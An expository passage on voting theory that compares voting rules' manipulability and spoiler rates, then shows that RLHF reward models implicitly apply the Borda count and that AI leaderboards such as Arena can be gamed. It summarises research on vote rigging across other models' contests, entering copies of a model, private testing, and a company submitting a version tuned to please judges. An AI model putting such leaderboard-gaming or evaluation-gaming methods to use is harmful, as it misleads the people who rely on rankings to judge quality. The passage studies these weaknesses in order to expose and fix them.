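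The strongest support for the spoiler claim is the first step of this proof, which shows that under these rules a coalition can manipulate every profile in which the Condorcet winner loses or does not exist. With three candidates, those are the profiles with a spoiler. The manipulation rate is therefore at least as high as the frequency of spoilers, and it can be much higher.

Score voting is manipulable in 81.9 per cent of the German elections, far more often than any other rule in the study, even though it satisfies contraction consistency as long as grades stay fixed. Part of the reason is that many people did not use the whole scale in the surveys, so they could gain influence through the mild lie of stretching their grades. If officials stretch the grades automatically, the rate falls to 29.7 per cent. That version is much less manipulable than ordinary score voting, even though it violates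 contraction consistency, as an earlier example showed.

Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated the tests with American surveys and four mathematical models of preferences, and the rules mostly kept the same order as in the surveys about German politicians. The rules' scores from the two sets of surveys have a correlation of 0.99. The main exception is the impartial culture model, under which most of the rules are manipulable almost every time.

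Durand cites studies of real ballots as evidence that instant runoff resists manipulation. The earliest, by John Chamberlin, Jerry Cohen and Clyde Coombs in 1984, analyzed five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association.

### How often spoilers occur

Fewer studies have counted spoilers in real elections. Graham-Squire and McCune report that David McCune and Jennifer Wilson found a spoiler effect in 2 of 170 American instant-runoff elections. Another analysis of 147 elections, not including Alaska's, found one that the Condorcet winner lost (Burlington, Vermont, in 2009) and one with no Condorcet winner. Both count as spoiler effects if several losers may withdraw at once, because each election's winner would have lost to some other candidate if everyone else had withdrawn.

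McCune and Wilson also compared instant runoff with plurality, and their work largely supported instant runoff's reputation for being almost free of spoilers, according to *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (Brubach, Jones and colleagues, 2026). That paper covers 999 Scottish council elections, most of which filled three or four seats. A spoiler here is a losing candidate whose removal from the ballots changes the set of winners.

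Scotland uses the single transferable vote (STV), the multi-winner form of instant runoff. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and officials transfer the votes above the quota to the next candidates on those ballots. If nobody reaches the quota, they eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes. The researchers found spoilers in 49 elections, or 4.9 per cent. Under Meek STV, a more elaborate version that adjusts the quota during the count, they found spoilers in 24.

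The Scottish rate is higher than the American one partly because a losing candidate's withdrawal can change the quota and the transfers of surplus votes as well as the order of elimination. Evidence for this explanation comes from a simpler rule with no quota, which eliminates the weakest candidate until the right number remain and has spoilers in only 6 of the 999 elections.

Under the Borda count, the number of elections with a spoiler depends heavily on how the rule scores candidates a voter leaves unranked. It is 44 if they get no points and 165 if each gets the points for the next free place on the ballot. In 65 of those 165 elections, one of the spoilers is the candidate with the fewest first choices. Under Scottish STV, the same is true in 9 of the 49 elections with a spoiler.

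The next table puts the two measures side by side. For Scotland it uses the closest multi-winner version of each rule.

| Rule | Manipulation rate, German surveys, 3 candidates | Threshold in Durand's model, 5 candidates | Elections with spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 2.0% | 0 | 2 of 170 (US); 49 of 999 (Scotland) |
| Instant runoff with Condorcet provision | 2.0% | not given | only if there is no Condorcet winner |
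| Maximin | 15.4% | 0.14 | 4 of 999 (Scotland) |
| Baldwin | 15.6% | 0.20 | only if there is no Condorcet winner |
| Plurality | 22.5% | 0.23 | 105 of 999 (Scotland) |
| Black | 23.1% | 0.25 | only if there is no Condorcet winner |
| Approval voting | 28.1% | not covered | none if approvals stay fixed |
| Score voting, grades stretched automatically | 29.7% | not covered | possible, but not counted |
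| Borda | 37.7% | 0.50 | 44 or 165 of 999 (Scotland) |
| Score voting | 81.9% | not covered | none if grades stay fixed |

Readers can compare the figures within each of the two middle columns. The American spoiler count is not comparable with the Scottish ones, which come from elections that fill several seats at once, and none of these counts is comparable with the manipulation rates. The Scottish voters also ranked the candidates for an STV election and might have ranked them differently under another rule.

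The common claim holds for some pairs of rules. Plurality does worse than instant runoff and Maximin on each measure, and the Borda count does worse than Maximin. But Maximin has far fewer spoilers than STV in Scotland, while in the German surveys it is manipulable nearly eight times as often as instant runoff. Score voting has no spoilers as long as grades stay fixed, but it has the highest manipulation rate of all the rules. It is unclear from the table whether plurality or the Borda count has more spoilers, although the Borda count is clearly more manipulable.

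### Simple and elaborate manipulations

A manipulation rate counts all manipulable profiles equally, whether the coalition needs an obvious plan or an elaborate one. This makes instant runoff look more vulnerable, relative to other rules, than it probably is. Two simple plans are for every member of the coalition to cast the same ballot, and for each member to move the coalition's candidate to the top and the honest winner to the bottom. At least one of these plans works in every FairVote profile that a coalition can manipulate under plurality, the Borda count or Maximin, but both fail in most of the FairVote profiles that a coalition can manipulate under instant runoff.

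The difficulty of calculating a manipulation did little to protect the Borda count. Walsh (2010) examined whether it protects STV in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*. In *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?*, Walsh (2011) mentions theoretical results suggesting that manipulation is often easy in practice.

Durand's program provides some evidence of this. Under Kemeny, Slater, Dodgson and Young, it is NP-hard even to find the winner when everyone votes honestly. Yet the program failed to determine whether a profile could be manipulated in only about 5 per cent of cases under Dodgson, and in very few under the other three. However, it had access to every ballot, which real manipulators do not.

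### Smaller coalitions

Durand's coalitions can include everyone who prefers the new winner, which may be almost half the electorate. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, propose instead finding the smallest number of voters who could manipulate the result. They study rules that give candidates points for their place on each ballot, under impartial culture.

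In that model, the gaps between the candidates' scores grow only with the square root of the number of voters. With a million voters, the gaps are on the order of a thousand points, and the smallest successful coalition is on the order of a thousand voters. Pritchard and Wilson show that only coalitions for the runner-up need to be considered, and that the best recruits are voters who rank the runner-up directly above the winner. With three candidates under the Borda count, a voter who ranks the runner-up first and the winner second can help by moving the winner to last place, while a voter who already ranks the runner-up first and the winner last can do nothing more.

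Which rule looks more manipulable can depend on the size of the coalitions considered. Donald Saari's claim that the Borda count is hard for small groups to manipulate comes from comparing points rules under only very small changes to the votes. Pritchard and Wilson report that the Borda count was the least manipulable of these rules with three options, but that the result does not extend to four. In the German elections, which also have three candidates, the Borda count is much more manipulable than plurality when coalitions can be any size.

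### When voters know nothing about other ballots

Another measure drops the assumption that manipulators know how everyone else will vote. Troyan and Morrill proposed it in 2020 for procedures in general, and Aziz and Lam applied it to voting in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021). A voter compares an honest ballot with a false one only by the best and worst results each could produce, across all the ways others might vote. The rule is *obviously manipulable* if, for some voter, a false ballot improves the best possible result or the worst one.

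Veto can fail this test in a small committee. Suppose three jurors award a prize to one of five nominees. Each juror rejects one nominee, the nominee with the fewest rejections wins, and ties go to the oldest. One juror ranks the nominees a, b, c, d, e, where d is the oldest and e the youngest.

If she honestly rejects e, then d wins unless another juror rejects d. If she rejects d instead, the worst result she can get is c. The other two jurors can reject at most two of a, b and c, so at least one of these three has no rejections and wins any tie with the younger e. She can see that lying protects her from d without knowing anything about the other jurors. Aziz and Lam show that veto is obviously manipulable whenever there are at least two more options than voters.

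Plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and every rule that elects the Condorcet winner pass the test. Most of them pass because, when there are at least three voters and all but one put the same option first, that option wins whatever the remaining voter does. Any ballot she casts could therefore lead to her favourite or her least preferred option, so lying cannot improve her best or worst possible outcome.

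This test does not distinguish between rules whose manipulation rates in the German surveys range from 2 to 38 per cent. Aziz and Lam note that even plurality passes, although people generally consider it one of the easiest rules to manipulate. The differences appear only when voters have some idea of how others will vote, as they did in Eggers and Nowacki's comparison of plurality and instant runoff.

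## Reward models trained on pooled human comparisons

Developers of AI chatbots often use something close to the Borda count without having chosen it. The Borda count was one of the more manipulable rules in the German elections.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare a chatbot's answers in pairs. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. When annotators disagree, the reward model has to combine their conflicting judgments into a single set of scores.

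### From comparisons to scores

An annotator typically sees a prompt, such as "Describe Paris", with two answers, and picks the one she prefers. Write r(a) for the score that the reward model gives to answer a. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns any two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

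Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Each answer's chance depends only on the gap between the scores. With equal scores, each answer has a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 raises a's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds

−log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

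to a total called the loss, which the training program tries to make small. A choice that the formula gave a 90 per cent chance adds about 0.1, and one that it gave a 10 per cent chance adds about 2.3. A standard version also penalises large scores. Without the penalty, an answer that won every comparison would have no best score, because a higher one would always fit better.

Developers then tune the chatbot. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the ideal result of this step is a chatbot whose new probability of giving answer a is proportional to

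(old probability of a) × exp(β × r(a)),

where β sets how strongly the scores count. If β is large, even a small lead in score can move most of the probability to one answer.

### What pooling hides

The loss does not record who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for information that affects annotators' choices but never reaches the reward model. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

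Comparisons also omit how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. Suppose everyone values answer a at 0, half of the annotators value answer b at 3, and the other half value b at −1. Each answer wins half the time, and b is worth 1 on average. If the two values of b were 1 and −3 instead, each answer would still win half the time, but b would be worth −1 on average. No training method can distinguish these cases from the comparisons alone.

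Developers could recover some of this information by recording which annotator made each comparison. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough, under mild conditions, to identify the different types of annotator, while one is not.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each kind of judgment and a third on both. They then used each model to score 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52 per cent of pairs, the harmlessness model in 4 per cent and the combined model in 25 per cent.

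In the original data, a reward model could often infer from the prompt which standard the annotators had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard to magnify the problem. They also trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range cut the 25 per cent to 13 per cent, because the range was wide where the two standards conflicted.

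### The Borda count in the fitted scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count if

- annotators compare pairs of answers chosen uniformly at random,
- the developers have unlimited data, and
- the reward model can give any answer any score, whatever scores the others have.

The Borda count here is an answer's average win rate, meaning the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. It differs from counting points on ballots only in scale.

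The proof starts from the scores that minimize the loss. At those scores, no small change in r(a) lowers the loss, which is true only when the average win rate that the formula predicts for a equals a's actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score. The penalty for large scores changes the equation slightly but not the order. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

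The five voters from the earlier Borda example can serve as annotators. Three rank the answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a.

| Answer | Share preferring it to a | Share preferring it to b | Share preferring it to c | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Answer b gets the highest score, although three of the five annotators prefer a to b. Without a penalty for large scores, the best fit puts b 0.31 above a, and c 1.24 below a. The formula then predicts that b beats a 58 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40, and that b beats c 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 100. The two predictions average 70 per cent, which matches the true average, as the best fit must.

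Tuning magnifies the result. If the chatbot gave the three answers equally often before tuning, it would afterwards give b 51 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 95 per cent with β = 10.

If c drops out of the dataset, a beats b by 60 per cent to 40 and gets the higher score.

The annotators who prefer a can also put it first by lying. They already choose a over b, so they cannot help a more in that comparison. But if two of them report that they prefer c to b, the share reporting a preference for b over c falls from 100 per cent to 60. Then b's average win rate drops to 0.5, c's rises to 0.4, and a leads with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

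The condition on which pairs annotators compare matters. Halpern and colleagues state a more general version of the theorem that lets some answers come up more often than others, as long as the two answers in each pair are independent random draws. An answer's Borda count is then its chance of beating a random draw, with a draw of the same answer counted as a tie. Answer b does 10 percentage points worse than a against draws of a or b, but 40 points better against draws of c, so b ranks first only if c makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

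If the draws are not independent, the scores may not follow the Borda count. Suppose the annotators compare a with b and a with c, but never b with c. The scores can then fit both comparisons exactly, and a ranks first. Answers b and c tie, even though all five annotators would choose b over c.

### Luce's condition for each annotator, Arrow's for the group

Two of the conditions called IIA are relevant here. The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of a formula that satisfies Luce's IIA. For a longer list, each answer's probability of being chosen is proportional to exp(r), so the odds of a against b depend only on r(a) and r(b), whatever else is on the list. The reward model is therefore fitted as if every choice came from one typical person who satisfies Luce's condition.

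Arrow's IIA applies instead to the group's ordering. The fitted scores follow the Borda count, so they violate both Arrow's IIA and contraction consistency, as in the five-annotator example.

Arrow's condition can fail even if every annotator satisfies Luce's. An annotator who always follows her ranking behaves almost exactly like a Bradley–Terry chooser whose scores are very far apart, so all five could satisfy Luce's condition. The failure arises when training fits a single set of scores to people who disagree. If a single set matched all the pooled comparisons, the higher-scoring of any two answers would be the one a majority preferred, and c could not reverse the order of a and b.

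### Near-duplicate answers

Pooling can also make Luce's condition false for the group, especially when some answers are nearly the same. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a chatbot that guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of the people like dogs and half like cats, so when offered "dog" and "cat", they choose each half the time. If the chatbot adds "feline", the cat lovers split their choices evenly between "cat" and "feline" while "dog" still gets half, so the odds of "dog" against "cat" go from even to two to one.

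A reward model that assumes Luce's IIA can score a less popular kind of answer above a more popular one when annotators choose from three or more answers. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 per cent prefer another, and that each list has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other. If the majority splits evenly between its two answers, each gets 30 per cent of the choices and the third answer gets 40, so the less popular kind receives the higher score. If annotators instead choose between one answer of each kind, the popular kind wins by 60 to 40 and receives the higher score.

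Xu and colleagues reproduced the failure with real text, using answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 stood in for human annotators and chose answers written by GPT-4 over shorter ones by GPT-3.5 about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the choices in a test, but one trained on lists of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer predicted fewer than half. The experiment used a single prompt and simulated annotators, but the same arithmetic would apply to people. Developers who collect rankings of several answers often break them into pairs, according to Halpern and colleagues, and this avoids the failure.

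Pairwise comparisons are not enough for methods that score an answer by the chatbot's own probability of giving it. Xu and colleagues consider two ideas, one preferred by 60 per cent of people and the other by 40 per cent. Suppose the popular idea can be worded in 10 ways and the other in 100. To match the comparisons, each wording of the popular idea must be one and a half times as probable as each wording of the other. The chatbot then expresses the popular idea only 13 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

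Standard reward models trained on pairs have a different problem with near-duplicates, which comes from the Borda count. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define approximate clones as very similar answers that every annotator values almost equally. They prove that adding one can change the fitted scores substantially, however close the copy is to the original.

Suppose the five annotators' dataset contains several wordings of a, and they compare pairs of answers drawn at random. Answer b ranks first only if c makes up more than a fifth of the answers. With three wordings of a, c is one of five answers, and a and b tie. With four wordings, a leads, although no annotator's opinion has changed. Whoever supplies the answers can therefore influence the scores, much as a party can influence a Borda count by nominating extra candidates.

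Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so a group of copies gets roughly the weight that one copy would get alone. If b and c each get a third of the weight and the wordings of a together get the other third, b ranks first however many wordings a has.

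The weights remove the effect of copies but not of c itself. If c drops out, a still overtakes b. The weights also do not treat b and c as copies of each other. Although b and c are clones in the voting sense, all five annotators prefer b to c, so the two are not approximate clones.

Halpern and colleagues tested their method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, but descriptions about art came first once near-duplicates were added to the dataset. The weighted version gave nearly the same scores with and without the near-duplicates. The researchers designed this case to illustrate the problem, and they say it does not show how common near-duplicates are in practice. They add that the weights depend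 on how developers choose to measure similarity.

### When everyone prefers the same answer

An and Du argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that a training loss acts as an implicit voting rule. In 2024, Luise Ge, Daniel Halpern and colleagues found that it can fail even unanimity, a standard requirement for voting rules. Unanimity means that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score.

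The Borda count satisfies unanimity, and so does a reward model that can score each answer separately. But real reward models calculate every score from the same parameters, so a change that improves one score may make another worse.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the example from the 2024 paper. Each answer has two numerical features, and the reward model scores it by a weighted sum of them. One group of annotators likes both features equally, while the other dislikes the first and ignores the second, so the groups rank three answers with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders. For certain group sizes, the best-fitting reward model gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight of zero.

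Adding a near-copy of each answer hardly changes the best fit. The copy of the third answer is at (−ε, 2ε), where ε is tiny. The first group prefers this copy to the original because its features add up to more than zero, and the second group prefers it because its first feature is lower. But the reward model gives the copy a lower score because it rewards the first feature. This mistake adds almost nothing to the loss because the two scores are nearly equal, so the fit depends mostly on the disputed comparisons between answers that are further apart.

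Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail even with more flexible reward models, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with limits on its parameters. For reward models that only add up weighted features, they show that unanimity holds, under suitable assumptions, if the differences between compared answers point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. Even then, the scores may contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

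Hollender and Kraiczy argue that a failure of unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles than when they are a large group of annotators, who seldom agree completely. Some developers guide comparisons by principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one answer can easily be better than another by all three.

### Does averaging serve total welfare?

A defender of Borda-like scores could argue that b deserves to rank first in the five-annotator example. Suppose every annotator values her first choice at 10, her second at m and her last at 0. Then a is worth 30 in total and b is worth 20 + 3m, so b is better for the group whenever m is above 3.3. Maskin defended the Borda count in elections on similar grounds. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, though critics complain that such a rule favours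 bland answers over distinctive ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues partly support this defence. They prove that the scores rank answers by their average value to annotators if individual tastes vary around each answer's average in the same random way, independently for each answer. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about ordinary advice.

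They also construct a case that closely resembles the example of the five annotators. Sixty per cent of people value a at 10, b at 3 and c at 2. Another 30 per cent value them at 0, 3 and 2, and the remaining 10 per cent at 0, 1 and 2. On average a is worth 6, b 2.8 and c 2, and majorities rank the answers in the same order. Yet b gets the higher score because its average win rate is 0.65, compared with 0.6 for a. The Borda count can therefore rank answers differently from both majority vote and total welfare.

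Developers could use a different rule with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the shares of annotators who prefer one answer to another are enough to apply the Copeland or Maximin rule. *Nash learning from human feedback* avoids scores. In its simplest form, it trains the chatbot so that annotators prefer its answers to those of any other chatbot at least half the time. In the five-annotator example, the chatbot would always give answer a, whether or not c is an option, because majorities prefer a to both alternatives. If the majorities formed a cycle, the chatbot would choose at random among several answers.

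Halpern and colleagues report worst-case comparisons by Paul Gölz and colleagues, who assume that each annotator values answers between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with her values multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more reliably she picks the answer she values more. In the worst case for large η, the best possible average welfare is at least about η times what the Borda winner provides, and at most a fixed multiple of η² times. Nash learning limits this ratio to about η/2, the best guarantee possible for any method that uses one comparison per annotator. These results count against the Borda count as a safeguard, but they do not show which method does better with ordinary annotators.

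If annotators gave honest numerical ratings, developers could estimate average values directly. But ratings would let annotators exaggerate, which is what makes score voting so easy to manipulate.

### What deployed systems do

None of these papers examined the reward model of a deployed chatbot. The Borda theorem describes a standard way of training reward models under ideal conditions. In practice, developers have limited data. Procaccia and colleagues also point out that when a chatbot writes new answers for each comparison, each answer appears only once. The reward model then has to estimate how an answer would fare against others based on its similarity to answers in other comparisons.

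Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train the reward model only on the result, treating the minority's choices as noise. Under the same ideal conditions, this makes the scores follow the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote.

For the five annotators, this puts a first with two wins, b second with one and c last with none. Answer a stays first if c is removed, and its supporters have no reason to lie. The Copeland rule still violates contraction consistency when majorities form a cycle, and in Durand's model it is easier to manipulate than Maximin. Majority labels require several people to judge the same pair. If only one annotator judges each pair, her choice is the label, and the scores again follow average win rates.

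## Public leaderboards that rank AI models by votes

Public leaderboards also use the Bradley–Terry model to rank whole AI models, based on votes that anybody can cast. The best-known leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, then became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site fits one score per model to all the votes and lists the models from highest to lowest. It reports the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

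*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that consumers, investors and AI companies treat such rankings as a credible sign of quality. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site has about 300 models and that its main leaderboard, for text, has more than 5 million votes. Separate leaderboards for tasks such as coding and search have far fewer votes. The top models are close together: when Hays and colleagues wrote, the model in first place beat the one in twentieth only 58 per cent of the time, a gap of about 56 points.

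Five million votes spread over 300 models average about 110 per pair. With that many votes, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, more than the leader's eight-point edge over the twentieth model. Direct votes between two models are therefore weak evidence of which is better. To compensate, the Bradley–Terry model also uses their results against all the others, so a vote on two models can change a third model's rank.

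### A vote between two models that moves a third

Suppose that a site ranks three models and has 100 votes on each pair.

| Contest | Votes for the first model | Votes for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 52 | 48 |
| a against c | 70 | 30 |
| b against c | 75 | 25 |

When each pair of models gets the same number of votes, the scores rank the models by average win rate, as the Borda count does. Model b averages 61.5 per cent and model a averages 61, so b ranks first with a score about 2.5 points higher, even though a beat b head to head.

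Two more visitors then compare b with c, without reading an answer from model a, and both prefer c. Model b's average falls to 60.8 per cent, and model a now ranks first in the new scores by about one point.

The two votes would change only the row for b against c in a table of head-to-head results. Model a beats both rivals before and after, so it remains the Condorcet winner.

Whether the site is wrong to rank b first depends on how many votes it has collected. Two equally good models could easily split 100 votes 52 to 48, so their records against c are useful evidence about which is better. But if the same percentages came from 10,000 votes on each pair, chance could not explain them. Visitors would really prefer a to b, and the site would still rank b first, because no single set of scores could match all three results.

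### Votes in other models' contests

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how much this dependence could help someone promote one model. They added simulated votes to about 1.7 million public votes on 129 models and refitted the scores, without interfering with the live site.

With 129 models, a given model appears in only about 310 of 20,000 random contests, so a dishonest voter who tries to promote it only in those contests wastes almost all of the votes. Min and colleagues compared this approach with one that uses every contest, each time choosing the result that most improves the target model's score relative to the model ranked one place above it. The target models started in 92nd place on average.

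| New votes | Places gained, voting only in the target's contests | Places gained, voting in all contests |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

In another test, the target model rose five or six places without appearing in any of the new contests. Min and colleagues also state that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, although their breakdown by number of votes starts at 5,000.

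These gains were simulated under favourable conditions, in which the voters know which models they are judging and nobody removes their votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes already cast, so manipulating a leaderboard with 5 million votes would take about three times as many as manipulating one with 1.7 million. They also found that dishonest votes help a model most when a cluster of other models has slightly higher scores.

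False votes for the target model in its own contests would distort the result under any voting rule. With Bradley–Terry scores, false votes in contests between other models can also help the target.

### Adding and removing models

Companies can also change the ranking by changing the list of models. In the three-model example, a leads after the two extra votes. If somebody enters a copy of c that gets the same results, b's average rises to 65 per cent and a's to 64, so b returns to first place. A clone can help a party in a Borda election in the same way.

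Fleisig and colleagues looked for this effect in about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. When they removed one family of models at a time, such as all the versions of Claude, some of the remaining models moved by as many as four places. Removing a family also removes many votes, which could reorder the others by chance, so they compared the results with random removals of equally many votes. Chance accounted for only some of the movement. When they removed single models instead, the effect was larger than random removals could produce for 38 per cent of models.

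They then added ten copies of whichever model would help a chosen target most. Most targets rose one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th. This assumes that the site would accept ten copies and that each would repeat the original's results exactly.

Hays and colleagues show that copies can help for a different reason, even if the Bradley–Terry formula describes visitors' votes perfectly. Identical models get different scores by luck, and a company that enters several copies can advertise the one that scores highest. If ten companies with equally good models enter one each, each company has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36 per cent.

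In simulations based on the site's scores in January 2026, one extra copy lifted some models by seven or more places. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair. With unlimited votes, identical models would get identical scores, so this advantage would disappear, but the extra copy of c would still put b ahead of a.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies can get some of the same benefit without entering copies publicly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that companies could test several unreleased versions on the site under anonymous labels, then publish a score only for the version they chose to release. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta, shortly before it released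 Llama 4, and 10 to Google, but none to academic labs.

The best of several noisy scores overstates a model's strength on average. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling the site. It scored 1,069 under one label and 1,052 under the other, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

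Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company benefits from ordinary noise when it tests several versions and picks the highest score. The size of the benefit is less certain. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. If the top twenty models were evenly spaced over 56 points, a gain of 11 points would still move a model up three or four places.

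Private testing also lets a company find the version that visitors like best, which the site's operators consider a good thing, according to The Decoder. The ranking then rewards a better product, provided that the public gets the version that visitors judged. It was not clear that this condition held for Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to please human judges. They added the publicly available version separately and promised to change the site's rules.

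Singh and colleagues also objected that the site showed some companies' models more often than others'. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of all contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 per cent. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Arena has since made its rules stricter. Its April 2026 policy requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until visitors can judge it again. Companies may still test several versions in private, but according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of a model tested this way stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after its release. These votes correct a score that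 was high by chance, but they do not remove the advantage of having tried more versions and released the one that visitors prefer.

### Problems that no voting rule would solve

Some complaints about the site have little to do with how it combines votes. A company whose models appear more often sees more of the visitors' questions and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, taking 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training data from the site. On 500 questions drawn from the site, they beat a Llama model 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time. On a general knowledge test, the two versions trained on the site's data did slightly worse than the third. Arena pointed out that an AI model had judged the 500 contests, so the gain among real visitors may be different. But if visitors did prefer the trained model's answers, an honest count under any rule would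 favour it.

The mix of questions similarly affects a model's rank. Fleisig and colleagues calculated that one model would rise from 33rd place to 18th if enough additional votes concerned questions in Hungarian, a language it handles well. All of those votes could be sincere. Fleisig and colleagues also cite a warning by Siqi Liu, Marc Lanctot and others that developers could train models to specialise in whatever skills visitors' questions overrepresent. A site can reduce the problem by giving each type of question a fixed weight, but someone then has to choose the types and weights.

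Removing old models creates problems of both access and aggregation. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated four models competing on two types of task, with one type common at first and the other common later. When they withdrew one model halfway through, the other three finished in a different order than when all four stayed. The withdrawn model's early results still counted, but they no longer reflected what visitors were asking. Those outdated results affected the other models' Bradley–Terry scores, whereas in a head-to-head table they would stay in the withdrawn model's own rows.

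### Replacements and their costs

Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, a method that removes the advantage of lucky copies. Each company ranks its own models in advance, and no model can score higher than one its company ranked above it. For example, the two identical Cohere models scored 1,069 and 1,052 points. If Cohere had ranked the luckier one second, both would have counted as 1,052. A company cannot know in advance which copy will be lucky, so a second copy gives it almost no extra chance of a high score.

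The method relies on companies to know and reveal which of their models are better. A company might rank a weaker model first to protect it, for example because that model could lead a separate list of models that anyone can download. Hays and colleagues therefore also suggest a version that ignores a company's ranking wherever the votes clearly contradict it. Neither version stops c from reversing the order of a and b, because both assume the Bradley–Terry formula is correct.

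Another approach is to give less weight to models that resemble others, as Procaccia and colleagues did for near-duplicate answers. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer are often easy to find and merge, while near-duplicates are harder. Copies of whole models are also hard to detect, because the site may be unable to inspect the models and a company can disguise a copy with small changes. Even with perfect weights, the site would still count the original c.

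Fleisig and colleagues instead adapt Nauru's version of the Borda count, giving more weight to wins by models that do well head to head. In their tests, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

A *maximal lottery* removes c's influence in the example. It applies the idea behind Nash learning to whole models, giving each a probability of being chosen so that no rival beats a model drawn this way more than half the time. In the example, model a gets a probability of 100 per cent, with or without the two extra votes and however many copies of c there are.

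However, the lottery does not show whether b is better than c, and it does not use the indirect evidence that makes Bradley–Terry scores steadier when votes are few. If five more visitors preferred b to a, b would lead that contest by 53 to 52 and all the probability would move from a to b. The same votes would change the Bradley–Terry scores by only a few points.

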